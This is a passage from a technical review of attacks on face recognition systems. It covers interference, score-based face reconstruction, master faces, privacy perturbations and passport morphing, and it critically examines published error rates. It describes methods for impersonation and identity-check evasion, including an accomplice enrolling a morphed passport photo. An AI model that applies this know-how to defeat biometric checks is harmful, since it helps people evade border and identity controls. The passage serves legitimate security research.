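If undirected disturbance mostly causes false non-matches, an attacker may not need to calculate anything. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) disturbed a phone's camera with a radio signal from a copper loop held close to it, without opening or modifying the phone. The signal disrupted the image sensor's timing and put faint coloured vertical bars across the picture. This black-box attack uses no recognition model and has no chosen victim.

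The researchers displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and filmed each for eight seconds, with and without interference. They then compared frames of the same person using six open models and one commercial product, VeriLook. The table gives the FNMR without interference, then with it.

| Model | At FMR 0.1% | At FMR 1% | At FMR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.66% → 100% | 0.06% → 98.3% | 0.03% → 73.2% |
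| VeriLook | 0% → 22% | – | – |
| VGG-Face | 5.2% → 7.6% | 7.2% → 7.3% | 3.9% → 6.4% |
| SFace | 6.1% → 8.1% | 7.2% → 7.9% | 6.1% → 7.3% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% → 8.4% | 7.6% → 7.1% | 6.2% → 7.1% |
| buffalo_l and antelopev2 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

VeriLook has results only at 0.1% because the software does not allow a higher FMR.

The 100% is less alarming because it comes from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that its developers trained without identity labels, which makes it an unlikely choice for a border gate. The two strongest open face models did not fail at all. Fitzsimmons and Czajka credit ArcFace, the training method that both use. GhostFaceNet also uses ArcFace but did worse, which they attribute to its small size. The seven models differ in age, size and training data, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of size.

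The VeriLook result is the most relevant to real systems. It corresponds to 11 of the 50 people, and for each of them every comparison failed. The same pattern would appear if VeriLook could not find a usable face in the altered image, which is not quite the same as a low comparison score.

The changes for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet are too small to conclude much from, since differences of a point or two are probably noise. Without interference, VGG-Face has a higher FNMR at an FMR of 1% than at 0.1%, yet a looser threshold cannot increase false non-matches on the same set of scores.

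The thresholds are also uncertain because they rest on 1,225 non-mated pairs, where an FMR of 0.1% corresponds to about one pair. In the procedure the paper describes, both frames in a mated comparison come from the same clip, so the interference affected both. In a real probe attack, the system would compare a disturbed frame with a clean enrolment image, and the FNMR could be quite different.

The paper also reports that the interference could make one person match another, and did so in 96% of cases for VGG-Face at an FMR of 5%. This does not demonstrate impersonation, because if each face was compared with the other 49, chance alone would produce at least one false match for about 92% of them at that threshold. The evidence that the attack affects the FMR is therefore weak, as expected for an attack that does not target a specific person.

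### Can an impersonator pass at an FMR of one in a million?

A strict threshold is the obvious protection against impersonation, and it works in ordinary accuracy tests. Kim and colleagues tested it against a deliberate attacker. Their attack builds a new face image to use as the probe, rather than starting from the attacker's own photograph, and has no perturbation budget.

The attacker does not know the recognition model or the victim's face, but can submit up to 100 images and see the numerical score of each against the victim's enrolment image. Each score describes how close the unknown enrolled embedding y is to a known embedding xᵢ:

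sᵢ = xᵢ · y + errorᵢ

The attacker takes the xᵢ from a substitute model. The error term is small if the two models' embedding spaces are nearly isometric. With enough scores, the attacker can estimate the embedding y by least squares, much as a receiver's position can be calculated from its distances to several transmitters. A second network then turns this estimate into a face image.

One hundred scores cannot fully determine an embedding of several hundred numbers, so the researchers chose images that cover the directions in which faces vary most. They also corrected for differences between the two spaces and trained a more accurate network for the final picture. These improvements matter because a strict threshold leaves little room for error. With the earlier version of the attack, the average score on one black-box model was 0.33, against a threshold of about 0.52, and only about 0.2%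 of attempts passed.

On photographs from LFW, with thresholds set for an FMR of one in a million, the improved attack gave these results:

- In the white-box case, where the target was the attacker's own substitute model, 76.83% of attempts succeeded.
- On three black-box open models, the rates ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%.
- On Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, the rate was 92.8% at a confidence score of 99, the setting that Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

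Someone who submitted 100 photographs of random strangers at an FMR of one in a million would have about a 0.01% chance of a false match. At the same threshold, the FMR under black-box attack is 33% to 89%, and even the lowest of these rates is more than 3,000 times that chance. The nominal FMR is therefore almost useless for predicting how often an attacker who can read the scores will succeed.

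The exact figures deserve some caution. LFW has too few non-mated pairs to measure an FMR of one in a million, so Kim and colleagues estimated the thresholds from another collection. A preliminary experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same two models, gives 20%, while the main experiment gives 32.63%. Amazon does not publish the formula behind its confidence score, so a score of 99 does not translate directly into an FMR.

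Many real systems also do not meet these conditions. A phone or a border gate normally returns only a decision, not a numerical score. The researchers uploaded the pictures directly, so they did not have to get past a camera or liveness check. The reconstructed faces do not look much like the victims, which a human reviewer would probably notice. The most exposed case is an unsupervised online service where an insider or a poorly designed interface reveals the scores.

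### Master faces

A master face is a single image that matches many enrolled people. An attacker can make one without a photograph of a victim or scores from the victim's account. If it works, it raises the FMR across a whole population.

Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for master faces, which are images that each match many people. In each of 1,000 rounds, an image generator produces 22 faces, a recognition model compares each with a collection of enrolled faces, and the algorithm uses the average scores to choose the next 22. The researchers suggest that master faces exist because embeddings are spread unevenly, so an image that lands in a crowded region is close to many people.

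In the most successful white-box attack, one master face raised the FMR on LFW from 3.3% to 34.7%. A black-box attack on ArcFace used a master face made with a different model but the same collection of photographs, and raised the FMR from 12.3% to 26.3%. Both starting rates are extremely high because the researchers set the thresholds where the false match and false non-match rates were equal. A bank would need an FMR far below 12.3%.

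Master faces also transferred poorly to other systems. An attempt counted as a success if the false match rate (FMR) was merely higher than normal. With master faces made using a single model and a single collection, 9 of 12 attempts succeeded when the attacker knew the target's model and collection of enrolled faces. Only 1 of 48 succeeded when the target had a different architecture, training data and enrolled faces.

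Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that several later studies found these images did no better than randomly chosen faces against modern models. They revive the idea with a different search, looking for a small set of points in the embedding space that together lie within the threshold of as many people as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which fast approximate methods exist.

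The attacker must still learn how the target model arranges faces. Many applications use a commercial recognition service, and an attacker can buy access to the same one. The attacker uses it to compare pairs of public photographs and records the scores in a table. These scores determine the embeddings up to a rotation, which does not matter because rotating all the points leaves the distances between them unchanged. The attacker then reconstructs faces from the chosen points. Attacking the application itself takes only a few ordinary login attempts, and the attacker sees only whether each one is accepted or rejected.

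The results below are for five attempts on LFW faces. In each, the attacker could get scores from the recognition model but had no access to its parameters.

| Target | Nominal FMR | Five random faces | Five master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace (open model) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.054% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace (open model) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.076% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 1 in 10,000 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
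| Amazon Rekognition | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.046% |

Across all settings, which allowed 5 to 30 attempts, the success rate was 2.88 to 9.50 times that of random faces on ElasticFace and 1.75 to 6.57 times on Amazon's service. The largest and smallest ratios come from the strictest thresholds, where successes are very rare. The ratio of 1.75, for instance, comes from a success rate of 0.014% among 10,572 people, which is one or two faces.

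Paik and colleagues also made master faces on a substitute model and tested them on other systems. In most settings, these transferred faces matched more people than random faces did, but fewer than master faces tailored to the target. At a nominal FMR of 1 in 10,000, with five attempts on LFW, they matched 0.322% of people on the substitute itself (the white-box case) and 0.039% on Amazon's service, slightly fewer than random faces did. On a second collection, CASIA-WebFace, the transferred faces matched 0.189%, against 0.055% for random faces.

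Even the improved attack is a small threat to one person's account, since it fails more than 99% of the time at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with five attempts. It matters more in a search, where the attacker only needs to match someone. Suppose an office door uses ElasticFace at that threshold to compare each face with 100 enrolled employees. If the employees' embeddings are independent, five random faces have about a 5% chance of opening the door, and five master faces have about a 36% chance.

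## What does altering the enrolment image do to the error rates?

A comparison score does not depend on which image came first, so in a single comparison an altered enrolment image does as much damage as an equally altered probe. But an altered probe affects only one attempt or search, while an altered enrolment image affects every later comparison with its record. If a traveller uses a ten-year passport 20 times a year, its photograph is compared 200 times, so an alteration that works most of the time causes more than a hundred errors.

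Those errors all involve one enrolment record, so they barely change the system's overall false non-match rate (FNMR), just as one dodging traveller in 10,000 barely changes a border gate's FNMR.

An altered enrolment image must work against probe images that have not been taken yet, and it must still work after whatever face detection, cropping and resizing the operator applies. Many published tests left out one or both of these conditions, and two recent studies show how much this affects false non-matches.

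### How do privacy tools change a published photograph?

A privacy tool lets people avoid recognition by altering the photographs they post. If an operator collects and enrols those photographs, a new, unaltered picture of the same person should score below the threshold.

LowKey, a privacy tool from 2021, works much like projected gradient descent (PGD) on a probe, with some additions. Let A stand for the steps that detect, crop, align and resize the face, G for a slight blur, and LPIPS for a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. In the single-model version tested by Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, the tool looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

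L(x′) = ( ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖² ) ÷ ‖f(A(x))‖ − γ · LPIPS(x, x′)

The first term pushes the embedding of the altered photograph away from that of the original. The second does the same for a blurred copy, so that the effect does not depend entirely on fine detail that resizing might remove. The last term, weighted by γ, penalises visible changes. The original LowKey also sums the loss over several recognition models to help the alteration transfer to an unknown one.

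In this formula, the tool uses the original photograph as a stand-in for the future probe. Including A is also important because the tool alters a full-size photograph and has to calculate how each pixel affects the small face crop that reaches the recognition model.

### What if the operator uses a different face detector?

Step A in the formula uses one particular face detector, and the operator may use another. Croft and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch. They took 3,000 photographs of 300 people from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity pictures, and altered all of them with three attacks: LowKey, TIP-IM (another privacy method) and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which resembles PGD but carries part of each step's direction into the next. They repeated this with seven detectors and four resizing methods, which gave 33 altered galleries. One unaltered photograph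 of each person served as the probe. The attacker had the same ArcFace model as the target system, so only the preprocessing differed.

The table shows the results for LowKey when the attacker used the MTCNN detector. Each detector had its own threshold, set at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%.

| Detector in the target system | Score against the altered copy of the same photograph | Average score against nine other altered photographs | Success rate |
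|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN (same as attacker) | −0.58 | −0.25 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | −0.02 | 99% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 0.33 | 96% |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 0.30 | 95% |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 0.17 | 94% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 0.18 | 66% |

The third column matters for enrolment because a real probe is a new photograph. Its scores are mostly closer to zero than those in the second column, as the earlier rule for stand-in photographs (s ≈ c × ŝ) predicts. MIM computed with nearest-neighbour resizing barely worked, so its results give a rough value for c. The altered photographs still scored 0.99 against their originals, and they scored 0.47 on average against other pictures of the same person. With c at 0.47, the rule turns a second-column score of −0.58 into −0.27, close to the measured −0.25.

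Higher similarity scores did not always bring higher success rates. With Dlib, the altered photographs scored 0.33 and nearly always failed to match, while with OpenCV they scored 0.18 and matched a third of the time. Dlib's crops probably raised this model's similarity scores for photographs of different people, which pushed the threshold up.

The worst cases came from other combinations. LowKey images computed for MediaPipe or CenterFace succeeded only 22% of the time against a system that used OpenCV, which is the source of the abstract's claim that the choice of detector can cut success by up to 78%. But LowKey still succeeded at least 90% of the time in 23 of the 42 pairings with mismatched detectors. TIP-IM, which randomly rotates and shifts the picture while computing the change, never fell below 51%, although it was also allowed larger changes (up to 12 brightness levels, against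 8 for the other two). Apart from MIM's failure with nearest-neighbour resizing, the resizing method made little difference.

An attacker who has full knowledge of the recognition model can still fail by guessing the wrong detector. The size of the effect in practice is less certain. An FMR of 5% means a low threshold, which makes it harder to avoid a match, and at a stricter setting more of the altered photographs would have failed to match. On the other hand, the attack may be weaker than the main results suggest, because they used the face position found in the original photograph. When Croft and colleagues ran the detector again on the altered pictures, the box moved slightly and LowKey's score against the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30, even with the right detector. The paper also reports an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, but if changes are capped at 12 brightness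 levels, that measure cannot fall below about 26. Either the pictures changed more than the stated budget allows, or the measure uses a different scale.

Computing the change over many preprocessing settings at once partly solves this problem. Averaging the loss over nine randomly varied versions raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. When the detectors matched, averaging weakened the effect, moving the score against the original from −0.58 to −0.17, but success stayed at 100%.

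### Do earlier claims of protection hold up?

Croft and colleagues used pictures that were already aligned and did not test the alignment step. That step is central to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), which examines the evaluation code or papers behind thirteen methods for protecting photographs. Published success rates often exceed 90% against models that the attacker did not have, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found no face alignment in any evaluation from after 2021 that they could read. Those tests shrank the whole photograph, or at most a box around the face, to the size the model accepts, which real systems do not do.

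Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore ran the same altered files through both kinds of preprocessing. They counted a success when the altered photograph's score against the same person's unaltered photograph fell below a threshold set for an FMR of 1%. The altered photograph was the probe and the unaltered one was the enrolment image, but the score is symmetric, so each result also applies to a single comparison with the roles reversed.

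The researchers tested MIM, limited to a change of 16 brightness levels per pixel, and their own attack, which concentrates the change on the face. The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019. The attacker never used the model under test, or any of the three newer models, to compute the alteration. For the last column, the attacker recomputed the alteration with the alignment step included, as LowKey does.

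| Attack and models tested | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, alteration recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, four standard models | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Face-concentrated attack, four standard models | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| MIM, three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Face-concentrated attack, three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

The loss comes mainly from resampling, the calculation of new pixel values when a picture changes size, and cropping away the background explains little of it. Shrinking a whole photograph from 256 by 256 pixels to 112 by 112 samples it at one set of positions. Alignment instead shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112, so the face ends up 1.28 times larger and is sampled at different positions. MIM's pattern is so fine that its effect depends on the exact sampling positions. On one model, MIM lost 55.5 percentage points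 when these positions moved by half an output pixel and nothing else changed. The face-concentrated attack uses coarser patterns and lost at most 3.5 points in the same test.

The error sometimes makes a method look less effective than it is. TIP-IM computes its change on aligned faces, and its success rate rose from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned ones, so the usual test had ranked it too low.

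The second problem is the threshold. Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four constants, one for each standard model, which Parlayıcı and colleagues trace back to 2021. These thresholds are meant to give an FMR of 1%. The actual FMR is 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, because shared backgrounds and framing make pictures of different people more similar. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods, correcting the threshold alone cut AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

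All these dodging figures come from comparing an altered photograph with its own original. In a more realistic test, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared altered photographs of 142 people with up to nine other pictures of each person, and counted an attack as successful only if none of them matched. They also adjusted the threshold for the number of pictures, because a stranger is more likely to match at least one of nine pictures than a single one. On one model, the threshold for an FMR of 1% rose from 0.228 with one picture to 0.322 with nine.

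On aligned faces, MIM succeeded 64.6% of the time against independent photographs of the person, compared with 37.2% against the person's own original in the same collection. Dodging was easier against independent photographs because they score lower to begin with and the threshold is higher. Some of them would have failed to match without any alteration, so the 64.6% figure overstates the effect of the alteration. MIM still did worse on aligned faces than on whole photographs, where it succeeded 92.1% of the time.

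These results undermine the published percentages more than the idea behind the tools. The claimed protection falls only from about 93% to 86% for the strongest attack on older models, but from 41% to 2% for a basic attack on newer models. In a test on Face++, a commercial service, MIM provided 13.1% protection, while the usual method had predicted 72.0%. Including alignment in the attack restores much of the lost protection, and LowKey already included it in 2021.

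Parlayıcı and colleagues found that their face-concentrated attack succeeded 86.0% of the time with MTCNN and 84.5% with RetinaFace, because alignment maps the eyes, nose and mouth to nearly the same places whichever detector finds them. The losses Croft and colleagues measured are therefore probably larger than they would be in a system that aligns every face.

Neither study covers an operator that holds both altered and unaltered photographs of the same person. If each of ten altered photographs had a 90% chance of failing to match a given probe, and the failures were independent, all ten would fail only about 35% of the time. One good unaltered photograph would often be enough for a match.

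### Why can one stored image match two people?

An attacker can also use the enrolment image to cause false matches. Suppose someone on a watchlist wants to travel under an accomplice's name. The accomplice applies for a passport with a photograph that resembles them both. The officer accepts it as a fair likeness of the applicant, and either person can then pass the gate. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, call this a multiple-identity image and explain it through the geometry of embeddings.

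Strangers' embeddings lie close to right angles to each other. Let p and q be the embeddings of the two people's photographs, and suppose that p · q = 0. The point halfway between them, scaled back to length one, is

m = (p + q) ÷ √2

and its score against either person is

p · m = q · m = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71

This corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, while the ArcFace threshold of 0.36 allows angles of up to 69 degrees. A picture whose embedding lies at the midpoint therefore matches both photographs by a wide margin.

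At the gate, the system compares the stored picture with a new photograph, which weakens the match. If a person's new photograph scores c against the one used to make the midpoint, the stand-in rule gives a score of about c ÷ √2. With c = 0.7, the result is 0.49, which passes at 0.36 but fails at a strict threshold of 0.54. More generally, the attack works on both people if

c ≥ √2 × T

for each of them. An honest traveller needs only c ≥ T. A stricter threshold therefore stops the attack only when it brings honest travellers close to rejection too, unless the system's scores for genuine pairs are so high that the operator can set T above 0.71. No picture can match two people whose embeddings are at right angles if both scores have to exceed that value.

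Andrews and colleagues calculated how often a perfect midpoint would succeed against three research models at an FMR of 0.1%. About 95% of attacks on randomly paired people would work with frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions, compared with about 40% with varied pictures from the web. The main difference is c, since two web pictures of the same person may differ in age, pose and lighting. Passport photos are deliberately uniform, which helps both honest travellers and attackers.

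### How close do real pictures come to the midpoint?

An attacker who knows the right embedding still needs a picture that produces it. Andrews and colleagues tried three ways of getting one, using the same 10,000 random pairings of 993 people. The first searched 2.8 million real photographs for the one closest to both faces. The second made a face morph, in which software finds 68 landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, stretches both pictures so that the landmarks coincide, and averages the colours. The third trained a network to turn embeddings back into pictures and gave it the midpoint between the two faces' embeddings.

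The table gives the share of attacks in which new photographs of both people matched, at an FMR of 0.1%. The attacker had access only to the first model. Morphing needs no recognition model.

| Method | SENet-128 (attacker's own model) | SENet-256 (similar model) | LightCNN (different model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search among real photographs | 8.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Face morph | 37.2% | 44.0% | 66.4% |
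| Picture generated from the midpoint | 76.9% | 71.0% | 54.2% |

The search failed because few strangers resemble both people. Andrews and colleagues estimate that it would need about a billion photographs to reach 50%. The generated pictures were less effective on a different model but still worked more than half the time, so keeping the deployed model secret offers limited protection. Attackers can also improve their chances by choosing an accomplice who looks like them. Morphs on LightCNN succeeded in about 77% of pairings when the accomplice came from the half of the population that most resembled the attacker.

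Stricter thresholds reduced these rates. At an FMR of 0.001%, morphs succeeded against LightCNN 19.7% of the time. But on varied web photographs, the same change raised the model's FNMR from 15.6% to 38.6%, which few operators would tolerate.

In 2019, all three methods left visible clues. The search often returned a face that looked like neither person, morphs had faint double edges, and generated faces blurred into the background. Andrews and colleagues doubted that an expert would mistake any of these images for either person, though they expected later methods to do better.

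### How well do morphs work in 2026?

*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) uses Arc2Face, an image generator built for faces. The method starts from the two people's ArcFace embeddings, which contain 512 numbers each. A second network converts each embedding into the kind of description that an image generator uses. The method then takes the point halfway between the two descriptions, along an arc instead of a straight line so that the result keeps a suitable length, and Arc2Face produces a new photograph from it. A separate input copies the pose and expression of one of the two people, and a final step replaces the background with plain white, as passport rules require.

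To measure the result, Di Domenico and colleagues use the Morphing Attack Potential (MAP), the measure that the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 recommends for testing how well recognition systems resist morphs. A single success rate depends heavily on which system and which new photographs the tester happens to choose. MAP instead reports a table of rates. Each row stands for a number of probes r and each column for a number of recognition systems k:

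MAP[r, k] = share of morphs for which at least k systems match at least r probes of each of the two people

Suppose a tester tries a morph on two systems, using three probes of each person. The first system matches the morph to three probes of the applicant and two of the accomplice. The second matches it to one of the applicant and three of the accomplice. The lower count sets the morph's level on each system, so it reaches level 2 on the first and level 1 on the second. It counts towards MAP[1, 1], MAP[2, 1] and MAP[1, 2], but not towards MAP[2, 2]. Rates further down the table cover morphs that match more probes of each person, and rates further to the right cover morphs that work on more systems.

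MAP is related to the FMR under attack but is a different measure. Each row of MAP fixes the number of probes, and averaging it over the columns gives the average share of morphs that beat a single system. The last column below shows that average for tests with one probe per person and three commercial systems, each at an FMR of 0.1%. FaceFusion and FaceMorpher are older tools that blend photographs using landmarks.

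| Faces | Morphing method | At least one system | At least two | All three | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (FEI collection) | Arc2Morph | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Real (FEI collection) | FaceFusion | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Real (FEI collection) | FaceMorpher | 97.9% | 91.7% | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Synthetic (ONOT collection) | Arc2Morph | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% | 82.6% |
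| Synthetic (ONOT collection) | FaceFusion | 94.1% | 86.7% | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Synthetic (ONOT collection) | FaceMorpher | 94.2% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 84.8% |

At a setting where one stranger in a thousand matches by accident, practically every Arc2Morph picture of real people matched both of them. On synthetic faces the result is mixed. Arc2Morph was the best at fooling at least one system, but three older methods did better at fooling all three. (The paper's text mentions only two, though its own table lists a third at 67.4%.)

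In a further test with ten probes per person, 84.3% of the Arc2Morph pictures matched all ten on all three systems. That figure overstates the method's success because Arc2Face also generated the probes, as Di Domenico and colleagues acknowledge. The most realistic test used six recognition systems and 612 pictures from working border gates, including some at Lisbon and Athens airports. Arc2Morph clearly beat the older methods in that test, although commercial software had judged the people in each pair to look alike.

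These rates are higher than most of those from 2019, even though the systems under attack are far more accurate. The geometry may explain this. A better model gives higher scores to new photographs of the same person. This raises c, which makes it easier for a midpoint to match both people. Improving ordinary accuracy may therefore do little to stop morphs unless developers also train models to resist them or operators set much stricter thresholds.

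The tests cover matching by software, but they do not show how often an official would accept the pictures as a likeness of the applicant, which the attack also requires.

### Can a perturbation help a morph?

An attacker can also target the morph-detection software that a passport office may use. In *Adversarially Perturbed Wavelet-based Morphed Face Generation*, O'Haire, Soleymani and colleagues (2021) first made morphs from pairs of lookalikes. They split each picture into coarse shapes and fine detail, averaged the coarsest part, and kept the stronger of the two signals everywhere else. They then used repeated gradient steps to add a faint perturbation, with a budget of 2, aimed at a morph detector to which they had full access.

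The detector's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen morph than to a randomly chosen genuine photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. This detector was almost perfect on ordinary morphs, but the perturbation lowered its AUC to 67%, 24% and 2% on three collections of photographs. An AUC of 2% means that it nearly always gave the genuine photograph the higher score.

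The perturbation does not have to change the comparison score to increase the number of false matches, because a morph has to pass two tests:

share of morphs that succeed = share that pass the detector × share of those that match both people

In an invented example, a detector lets through 5% of morphs and 80% of those match both people, so 4% of all morphs succeed. If the perturbation raises the share let through to 90% and the match rate stays at 80%, 72% succeed. O'Haire and colleagues give no match rates for the perturbed morphs, so it is unknown whether the rate would stay the same, but a change of two brightness levels aimed at a different network would probably have little effect on it. They also say that people could hardly detect the pictures, but they base this on a computed measure of image similarity, not a test with human reviewers.

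### Can one enrolled photograph match almost everyone?

The midpoint argument extends to more than two people, but the scores fall quickly as people are added. For n people whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other, the central point scores 1 ÷ √n against each. With c = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.36, it can match at most three people.

The limit disappears if strangers' embeddings are slightly bunched together. If any two strangers score ρ on average, the central point of a large group scores about √ρ against both its members and people outside the group. With an invented ρ of 0.1, that score is 0.32. Two strangers who score 0.1 are far from a match, but one image with an embedding near the central point could match a large part of the population at a lenient threshold.

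Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, describe an attacker who enrols a photograph of a real person with a faint perturbation meant to make it match everyone else too. A master face could serve the same purpose, but it is newly generated, while this attack alters a normal photograph and changes no colour value by more than 10 brightness levels. At each step, the method draws a small batch of other people's photographs and adjusts the perturbation to bring the image's embedding closer to theirs on average. After 5,000 steps, the researchers tested the image on people who had not appeared in any batch.

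The table shows the FMR on one collection, VGGFace2, before and after the alteration. The attacker had full access to each model.

| Model | Unaltered photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| VGG2 | 6.0% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 11% | 66% |
| VGG | 9.8% | 32% |
| InsightFace (trained with ArcFace) | 7.5% | 23% |

Error rates were nearly the same for the people used to compute the perturbation and for new people. As with a master face, the perturbation apparently moves the image towards a crowded region of the embedding space rather than towards particular people. The crowding evidently varies greatly between models, since the same method made one model match the image to nearly everybody but only tripled InsightFace's FMR.

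The attack looks stronger in these results than it would be at a border gate, for two reasons. First, as in the 2021 study of master faces, the thresholds are set where the two error rates are equal, so between 6% and 11% of strangers already matched the unaltered photographs. At a gate's stricter threshold, an image with a moderate score against everyone could match almost no one. Second, the rates in the table count only matches with other people, but the attack also requires the altered photograph to keep matching its owner. Otherwise, the owner's first failed attempt would draw attention to the record.

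## What changes when the attacker alters both images?

An attacker who can alter both images can split the change needed to move the pair across the match threshold, instead of moving one embedding the whole distance. Each image then needs a smaller and less visible alteration. The attacker can also make two full-sized changes and succeed on pairs where a single change would fail. The gain depends on the directions the two embeddings move. Badly coordinated alterations add very little, and two dodging alterations of the same kind can restore the match that the attacker wanted to prevent.

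### How far can two alterations move the score?

Let θ be the angle between the embeddings of the enrolment image and the probe. Suppose the attacker can turn the enrolment embedding by at most an angle a, and the probe embedding by at most b. The triangle inequality then limits the new angle θ′, because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The inequality holds for the angle itself but not for the usual cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, as Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*.

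The route from the altered enrolment embedding to the altered probe embedding by way of the two originals covers at most a + θ + b, so θ′ cannot be larger than that. The same argument with the roles swapped gives θ ≤ a + θ′ + b. Together,

θ − (a + b) ≤ θ′ ≤ θ + (a + b)

A dodger aims for the upper limit and an impersonator for the lower one.

In an invented example, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.36, or an angle of 68.9°, and the attacker can turn each embedding by 15° in whichever direction helps most.

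| Pair | Neither image altered | One altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mated | 0.70 (45.6°), match | 0.49 (60.6°), match | 0.25 (75.6°), no match |
| Non-mated | 0.05 (87.1°), no match | 0.31 (72.1°), no match | 0.54 (57.1°), match |

For both pairs, the attack fails if the attacker alters one image but succeeds if they alter both. The dodger needs a total of 23.3° to just reach the threshold and the impersonator needs 18.2°, or about 12° and 9° per image if they split the movement equally. For small changes, the angle grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation budget ε, so an attack that needs ε = 8 on one image might need only about ε = 4 on each of two. This helps an attacker whose pictures have to pass inspection.

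The bound also lets a tester calculate a ceiling on the error rates using only unaltered images. If the attacker can turn the embeddings by 30° in total, only mated pairs that start more than 38.9° apart can cross the 68.9° threshold and fail to match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) under attack is therefore at most the share of mated pairs that score below 0.78 (cos 38.9°). With one alteration of 15°, the cut-off is 0.59. The false match rate (FMR) under attack is at most the share of non-mated pairs that score at least −0.15 with two alterations, or at least 0.11 with one.

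Andrews and colleagues found that mated pairs centre on angles of about 40° to 60°, depending on the model and the photographs, and non-mated pairs on about 90°. Altering one image by 15° can make a non-mated pair match only if the two images start within 83.9° of each other, which is true of fewer than half of these pairs. Altering both images by 15° can produce a match for pairs up to 98.9° apart, which includes most of them. The second alteration could therefore expose far more pairs than the first, although real attacks will not always achieve exactly 15° in the ideal direction.

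Nothing so far connects the angles to the pixels. One way to do so is to assume that the network is L-Lipschitz, which means that changing an image by some amount never moves its embedding by more than L times that amount:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

By the triangle inequality, the ordinary distance between the two embeddings can change by at most L(ε₁ + ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the budgets for the enrolment image and the probe. The mated pair in the example starts at a distance of 0.77 and fails only if that distance reaches 1.13, so no pair of alterations within these budgets can make it fail if L(ε₁ + ε₂) is below 0.36. For the non-mated pair, the limit is 0.25.

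This condition is hard to meet. Shifting every colour value in a 112 by 112 pixel crop by 8 brightness levels produces an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. L would have to be below 0.03 to guarantee the mated match when both images change by that much. Ordinary networks evidently have a much larger L, since projected gradient descent (PGD) defeats them with much smaller changes, but developers can build certified models with a known and deliberately small L.

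The distance version is also looser than the angle version, because it measures straight lines through the sphere the embeddings lie on. For the mated pair with two 15° movements, it guarantees only that the score stays above 0.16, while the angle version guarantees 0.25. Schubert shows that the angle version is the tightest possible bound when nothing else is known about the embeddings.

### Why does coordination matter?

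The attacker can reach the bound only if all four embeddings lie on a single arc. In a space of several hundred dimensions, if an embedding moves in almost any other direction, part of that movement doesn't help the attacker reach the bound.

A simple case shows how much. Suppose that each embedding moves in a direction perpendicular to both original embeddings. Let w be the cosine between the two directions of movement, so that w is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The new score is then

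s′ = s · cos a · cos b + w · sin a · sin b

The first term is what remains of the original resemblance. The second is the resemblance that the alterations add or remove. The table applies the formula to the two example pairs, with both images moved by the same angle, either 15° or 60°.

| Pair and movement | One altered | Both, same direction | Both, perpendicular | Both, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
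| Mated (0.70), 15° | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Non-mated (0.05), 15° | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Mated (0.70), 60° | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.18 | −0.58 |
| Non-mated (0.05), 60° | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.01 | −0.74 |

With two perpendicular 15° movements, the mated pair's similarity falls only to 0.65, and the pair still matches by a wide margin. The same amount of movement in the ideal directions lowered it to 0.25. The non-mated pair's similarity hardly changes. An impersonator who alters both images without coordinating the changes therefore gains almost nothing, while a dodger gains a little.

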